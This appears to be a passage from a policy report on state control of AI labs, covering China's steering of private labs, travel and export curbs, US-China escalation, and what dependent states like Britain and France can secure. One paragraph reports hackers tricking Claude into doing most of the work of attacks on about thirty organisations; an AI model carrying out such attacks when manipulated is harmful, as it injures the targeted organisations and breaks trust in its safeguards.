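An American president would probably need an act of Congress, and about $2 trillion, to take over Anthropic. China's leaders face much weaker legal limits, but by December 2026 there was no public sign that they had nationalised a leading AI lab. Britain, France and most other countries have no frontier lab to nationalise, and depend on models that foreign companies can withdraw.

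### How Beijing steers private labs

The Chinese government has far more power over private companies than the American government does, so it has less need to own them. An essay in the Cairo Review calls this control without ownership "state steering". Many people in Washington assume that Beijing could nationalise its leading labs overnight, which the essay calls "partly true and mostly misleading".

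Beijing steers companies partly through Communist Party branches inside them. The party's constitution requires a branch in any firm with three or more party members. Officials can use a branch to communicate with managers and gather information without the state buying shares. The Cairo Review lists party channels among Beijing's tools but gives no example of one changing an AI lab's decision. Such decisions would rarely become public, so it is hard to tell how much the branches matter.

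Chinese companies have to register their models with the state, which lets officials object to them. In September 2026 China's cyberspace regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the country's best-known labs, on suspicion of passing their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

The state also pays for much of the industry. The government provided about $56 billion of the estimated $98 billion invested in Chinese AI in 2025, according to *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a study for the London think tank Chatham House. The agency that supervises China's big state companies has pushed them to build more computing capacity. The current five-year plan provides for the government to buy and lease compute, and for a national system to monitor and direct its use. If a private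 Chinese lab rents its computers from state companies, the government can control how much it trains without owning it.

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has good reasons to stop there. The best Chinese labs need elite engineers, contact with researchers abroad, paying customers and freedom to experiment. A nationalised lab could lose its best people and fall behind, even with priority access to the state's computers. Hallard foresaw much the same problem with an American seizure. In 2025 China passed a Private Economy Promotion Law, which reaffirmed the importance of private firms to the economy. The party could override the law at any time, so the protection it offers is weak, but it does suggest that the leadership wants people to keep founding companies.

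### Keeping people and technology in the country

China has long limited foreign travel by state-company executives, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics, according to 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026). In 2026 it extended these limits to private AI companies, starting with DeepSeek. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that by May, leading AI staff at firms including Alibaba needed official approval to go abroad. Some had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. In September officials told some executives in AI and chip making that their spouses and children needed permission too, even for short trips.

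These restrictions were informal, but new national rules that came into force on 15 September gave part of the policy a legal basis. Officials can now bar citizens who break the rules on importing and exporting technology from leaving China if they think those citizens have endangered its "industrial or technological security". The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that the government could define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

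Travel limits make a seizure less necessary, because the state can keep expertise in the country without owning the company. If the state did seize a company, the limits would also help it retain researchers. Anthropic's researchers could leave for a competitor or a foreign university if Washington took over the company, while Chinese researchers who resigned might not be allowed to work abroad. But according to Bloomberg's September report, the limits may lead ambitious specialists to leave China early in their careers, presumably before officials consider them important enough to stop.

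Beijing has also tightened its control over who can buy Chinese AI. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. The authorities investigated whether other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export law. In June and early July the commerce ministry met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Officials raised the idea of making any leak of proprietary AI technology a national security offence and of restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

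The rules that the government proposed on 16 October were milder than those talks suggested. The draft would add 40 technologies to China's export control list, banning the export of 14 and restricting the export of 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls would apply to companies that deployed a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not to those that only let foreigners use it over the internet. On 22 October, a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had completed the registration they needed to publish models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).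 The account added that AI companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

The Chinese draft controls the transfer of the technology but does not restrict its use. Washington did nearly the reverse in June, when it stopped foreigners from using two models whose weights had never left Anthropic's servers. The Chinese approach protects the labs' foreign income, which reduces what they need from the state. But under the registration requirement, the decision to publish a model's weights, which Chinese labs used to make themselves, now depends partly on an official's consent.

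### When Beijing might take ownership

The Cairo Review names five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

- One lab or model becomes indispensable while its owners resist the state's guidance, especially on military or security uses.
- A model causes a serious incident, such as a major cyberattack, help with a biological weapon or large-scale unrest.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for instance over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to compute.
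- The United States or its allies cross a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
- The state loses control over compute, for example because labs rely on foreign data centres or foreign investors in ways it finds unacceptable.

Even then, according to the essay, Beijing would probably try other measures before expropriation. It might tighten licences, place more party officials in the company, demand access to models, ration compute or restrict foreign sales. It would nationalise only if these measures failed, or if one company became both central and unmanageable.

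The essay appeared around June 2026, and events since then fit it fairly well. Beijing restricted travel further and drafted export rules, but left the labs' owners in place. However, "steering", like "soft nationalisation", is so broad that it covers almost anything short of a takeover. The list of conditions is more useful, because it implies that an ordinary dispute between a lab and the army would not lead to nationalisation.

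I think such a dispute is also unlikely to become public. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, sue it and win part of the case. A Chinese founder who needs official approval to travel would be much less inclined to try. So what Thompson and Smith worry about, a private company telling the armed forces what they may do, could hardly happen in China under present conditions. The fourth condition worries me more because it depends on what happens in American labs, which Beijing does not control.

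### DeepSeek and the Chinese army

The Cairo Review also says there is "no evidence" that Chinese labs have been deeply involved in the country's military industry. It contrasts them with Anthropic, which has engineers inside the National Security Agency.

Citing a Reuters report from October 2025, Bego writes in a Chatham House study that DeepSeek's technology underpins some of the Chinese army's experiments with drones that fly themselves, and that the armed forces are spreading it through their organisation. The state, including the military, is also an important early customer for new technology. Under its policy of "civil-military fusion", the state expects private firms to help modernise the armed forces. American officials often cite this policy when they argue that any technology a Chinese company develops could end up with the army.

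These accounts can be reconciled. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the Chinese army can build a model into a drone without asking the company. Military use therefore doesn't prove that DeepSeek's staff worked on the drones, and the American argument about civil-military fusion mostly concerns what companies could be made to do. But the Cairo Review's claim is too reassuring if readers take it to mean that the army makes little use of private AI. A lack of public evidence is also less informative in China, where courts and newspapers are unlikely to expose a secret contract. The Cairo Review essay argues against shutting China out of AI governance, and a low estimate of military involvement helps that argument.

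A hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 is further evidence for the essay's view. The hackers tricked Claude into attacking about thirty organisations, and Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. If Chinese labs had been supplying the state with equally good tools, it would have been odd for the hackers to risk using an American product whose maker could monitor them. But the evidence comes only from Anthropic, and Chinese models have improved a great deal since then.

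Open weights also weaken the army's motive for a takeover. A company that has given its model away can't refuse to supply it, switch it off or change it in the middle of an operation. The motive would grow if Beijing told labs to stop publishing their best models. At a meeting in May, Chinese legal experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release for the most sensitive frontier models, according to a summary in an official court journal. Under such a ban, the army would need a lab's cooperation to get those models, although the lab would have little room to refuse.

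### How each side's moves alarm the other

American officials see DeepSeek in Chinese drones and conclude that Chinese labs are already part of the state, and Chinese analysts conclude the same about American labs. According to the Cairo Review, they see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the engineers at the National Security Agency as proof that Washington won't let a company's principles override national security. They also notice that a former director of the agency joined OpenAI's board, and that American executives compare their products to nuclear weapons. The executives may mean this as a warning, but in Beijing it can sound as if they are describing an American weapons programme.

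Each government then has a reason to bring its own labs closer to the state, which worries the other more. Frazier (2025) warned in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* that treating AI as a security matter could become self-fulfilling in this way.

The best evidence that this is happening comes from the Reuters story about the summer meetings in China. Two of its sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests. The worry was reasonable, since the National Security Agency was reportedly already using Mythos on Chinese networks. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, said publicly that China needed its own Mythos.

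Fear of Mythos can't explain all of Beijing's measures, because officials began restricting travel at the start of 2026, before Anthropic announced the model. Bloomberg's sources linked the later tightening to Meta's purchase of Manus, which raised fears, as much economic as military, of losing technology and talent to a foreign buyer. American moves probably hastened controls that Beijing wanted anyway.

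Chips are a clearer example because both governments have had time to respond to each other. According to Bego, Washington cited civil-military fusion to justify limits on chip exports, and the limits made China more determined to make its own chips and chip-making machines. In 2025 China's apparent success alarmed Washington, which tightened the limits again. Bego thinks some reports have exaggerated China's progress, but even exaggerated reports may be enough to keep the cycle going.

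So far, this cycle has produced export rules, travel bans and closer ties between labs and security agencies. I know of no case in which either government has taken ownership of an AI lab in response to the other. A sudden breakthrough in one country might change that, since the Cairo Review lists a rival's breakthrough among the triggers for nationalisation in both. If one government did nationalise a lab, officials in the other would have a strong new argument for doing the same.

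The US and Chinese governments planned talks on AI after their leaders met in Beijing in May. The Cairo Review expresses hope for narrow agreements on reporting incidents and on keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists, but says it is politically impossible for Washington to share even a defensive version of Mythos. Narrow agreements might still help, since a government that is told about an incident doesn't have to guess what caused it.

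### States with nothing to seize

Iran could nationalise Anglo-Persian's oilfields in 1951 because they were in Iran. A government that depends on American models doesn't have that option. Britain comes closest, since Google DeepMind began in London and still has many researchers there. But Alphabet, an American company, owns it, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe DeepMind's best models as American products. If Britain seized the London offices, it would get office equipment and perhaps some code, but Alphabet could cut off access to the computers and the researchers could resign.

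According to figures in Woodward and Rogoyski's paper, the United States and China together hold about nine-tenths of the world's computing power for frontier AI, and no other country has a model in the top fifty. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, customers who used it through large cloud platforms also lost access. The order applied to Anthropic rather than to the platforms, so switching to another cloud company would not have helped them.

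European governments had been worrying about this for over a year. In February 2025 the Trump administration threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, and it later had the satellite company Maxar briefly withhold images, to press Kyiv into a minerals deal. Some European governments began to ask whether Washington could disable their F-35 fighters by stopping software support. In a March 2026 poll that Bego cites, 86 percent of Europeans thought it plausible that Washington would suddenly restrict their access to important technology.

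### What a dependent state can secure

Woodward and Rogoyski consider training a frontier model unrealistic for states with little AI capability, and they see no country outside the United States and China that is credibly on the way to doing so. Running a good model is much cheaper. The table uses cost estimates from their paper, except for the figure for Mistral, a French AI company, which comes from Bego.

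| Option | Rough cost | What still works if foreign access ends | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | More than $1 billion for a single large training run by 2027, plus data centres and staff | The model, as long as the chips last | Supply of new chips, and the cost of the next model |
| Run open-weight models on domestic computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Any model the state has already stored | Performance behind the frontier |
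| Build large data centres | $3 billion to $5 billion for 100,000 chips | The computers, if a domestic company operates them | Supply of chips, and a model to run |
| Negotiate guaranteed access | Political concessions | Perhaps an exemption, or time to switch | The other government's willingness to keep its promise |
| Invest in a domestic lab | €1.3 billion for one company's investment in Mistral | A supplier subject to national law | Chips, and probably performance |

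Open-weight models are the most practical protection against a cut-off, but only for a state that has already downloaded the weights and has enough computers to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together for Kimi K3. A government that uses such a model through somebody else's website can lose access to it as easily as to Fable 5.

Beijing could also forbid the release of new versions, and in July Washington was reportedly considering restricting the use of Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that organisations store model weights locally and use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, with an open-weight model as a fallback.

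A stored model would be good enough for a lot of military and security work. Woodward and Rogoyski list sorting through computer logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to repair first. It would help less against an enemy whose newer model finds flaws nobody has repaired. They describe this fallback as "a floor, not parity". Under the test for an essential technology, a dependent state could probably keep its forces working but might have to give up some missions in cyberspace.

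Data centres give countries less independence than politicians suggest. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in an index that the paper cites involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. An American company that runs a data centre in Europe is still subject to American law, which can force it to hand over data stored abroad. The Dutch defence ministry announced in April that it would build its own cloud for classified data, which addresses the risk of American access but doesn't provide an AI model to run on that cloud.

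An access agreement is the only option in the table that might give a state the newest American models during a dispute. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to ask for published criteria, advance warning and exemptions. Washington may want something in return, as it did with the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for chips and a huge data centre project.

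Such promises may not be enough, as satellite navigation shows. The United States ran GPS and kept the ability to deny it to others in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A promise is more reliable when breaking it would also hurt the country that made it. The Netherlands has this kind of leverage through ASML, whose machines the whole advanced chip industry needs, and Taiwan has it through TSMC, but most allies have nothing comparable.

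### Britain and France

Britain has chosen to run and test models rather than try to build models as advanced as the leading ones. It has committed £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and in April 2026 it launched a £500 million programme to invest in domestic AI companies. A group of British firms planned to release a national open-weight model by the end of the year. But Isambard-AI, the country's main public AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster used to train frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining weakness is mainly diplomatic, because domestic spending at this level cannot guarantee access to American models.

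France has an AI company to support in Mistral. Frazier describes how French officials promoted it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and how President Macron courted investors. That September, ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, citing Europe's strategic autonomy as a reason. The investor was a private Dutch company rather than the French state, but its motive resembled Churchill's in 1914, when he wanted to keep a fuel supplier out of Shell's hands.

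Bego is more optimistic than Woodward and Rogoyski about what such efforts can achieve. High defence spending could help smaller countries build up their own AI industries, and buyers may accept a worse product from a supplier they trust. Orders for the European satellite company Eutelsat rose in 2025 even though Starlink was far more advanced. Ukraine has become a leader in military drones without a frontier lab. These examples are persuasive for equipment that only has to be good enough, but less so for hacking, which often needs the newest model. Bego also leaves out the possibility of artificial general intelligence, the case where falling behind would matter most.

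If a state takes a large share in an AI company for security reasons, it may well be a country like France rather than the United States or China. The conditions that led Britain to buy into the Anglo-Persian Oil Company are more common in such countries: the companies need money, foreign buyers could take them over, and the owners might welcome the state as an investor. A stake would also cost far less than one in Anthropic. France could afford to nationalise Mistral outright, but it would gain little beyond what a large shareholding and a supply contract would give it, and it would still have to buy its chips from abroad.
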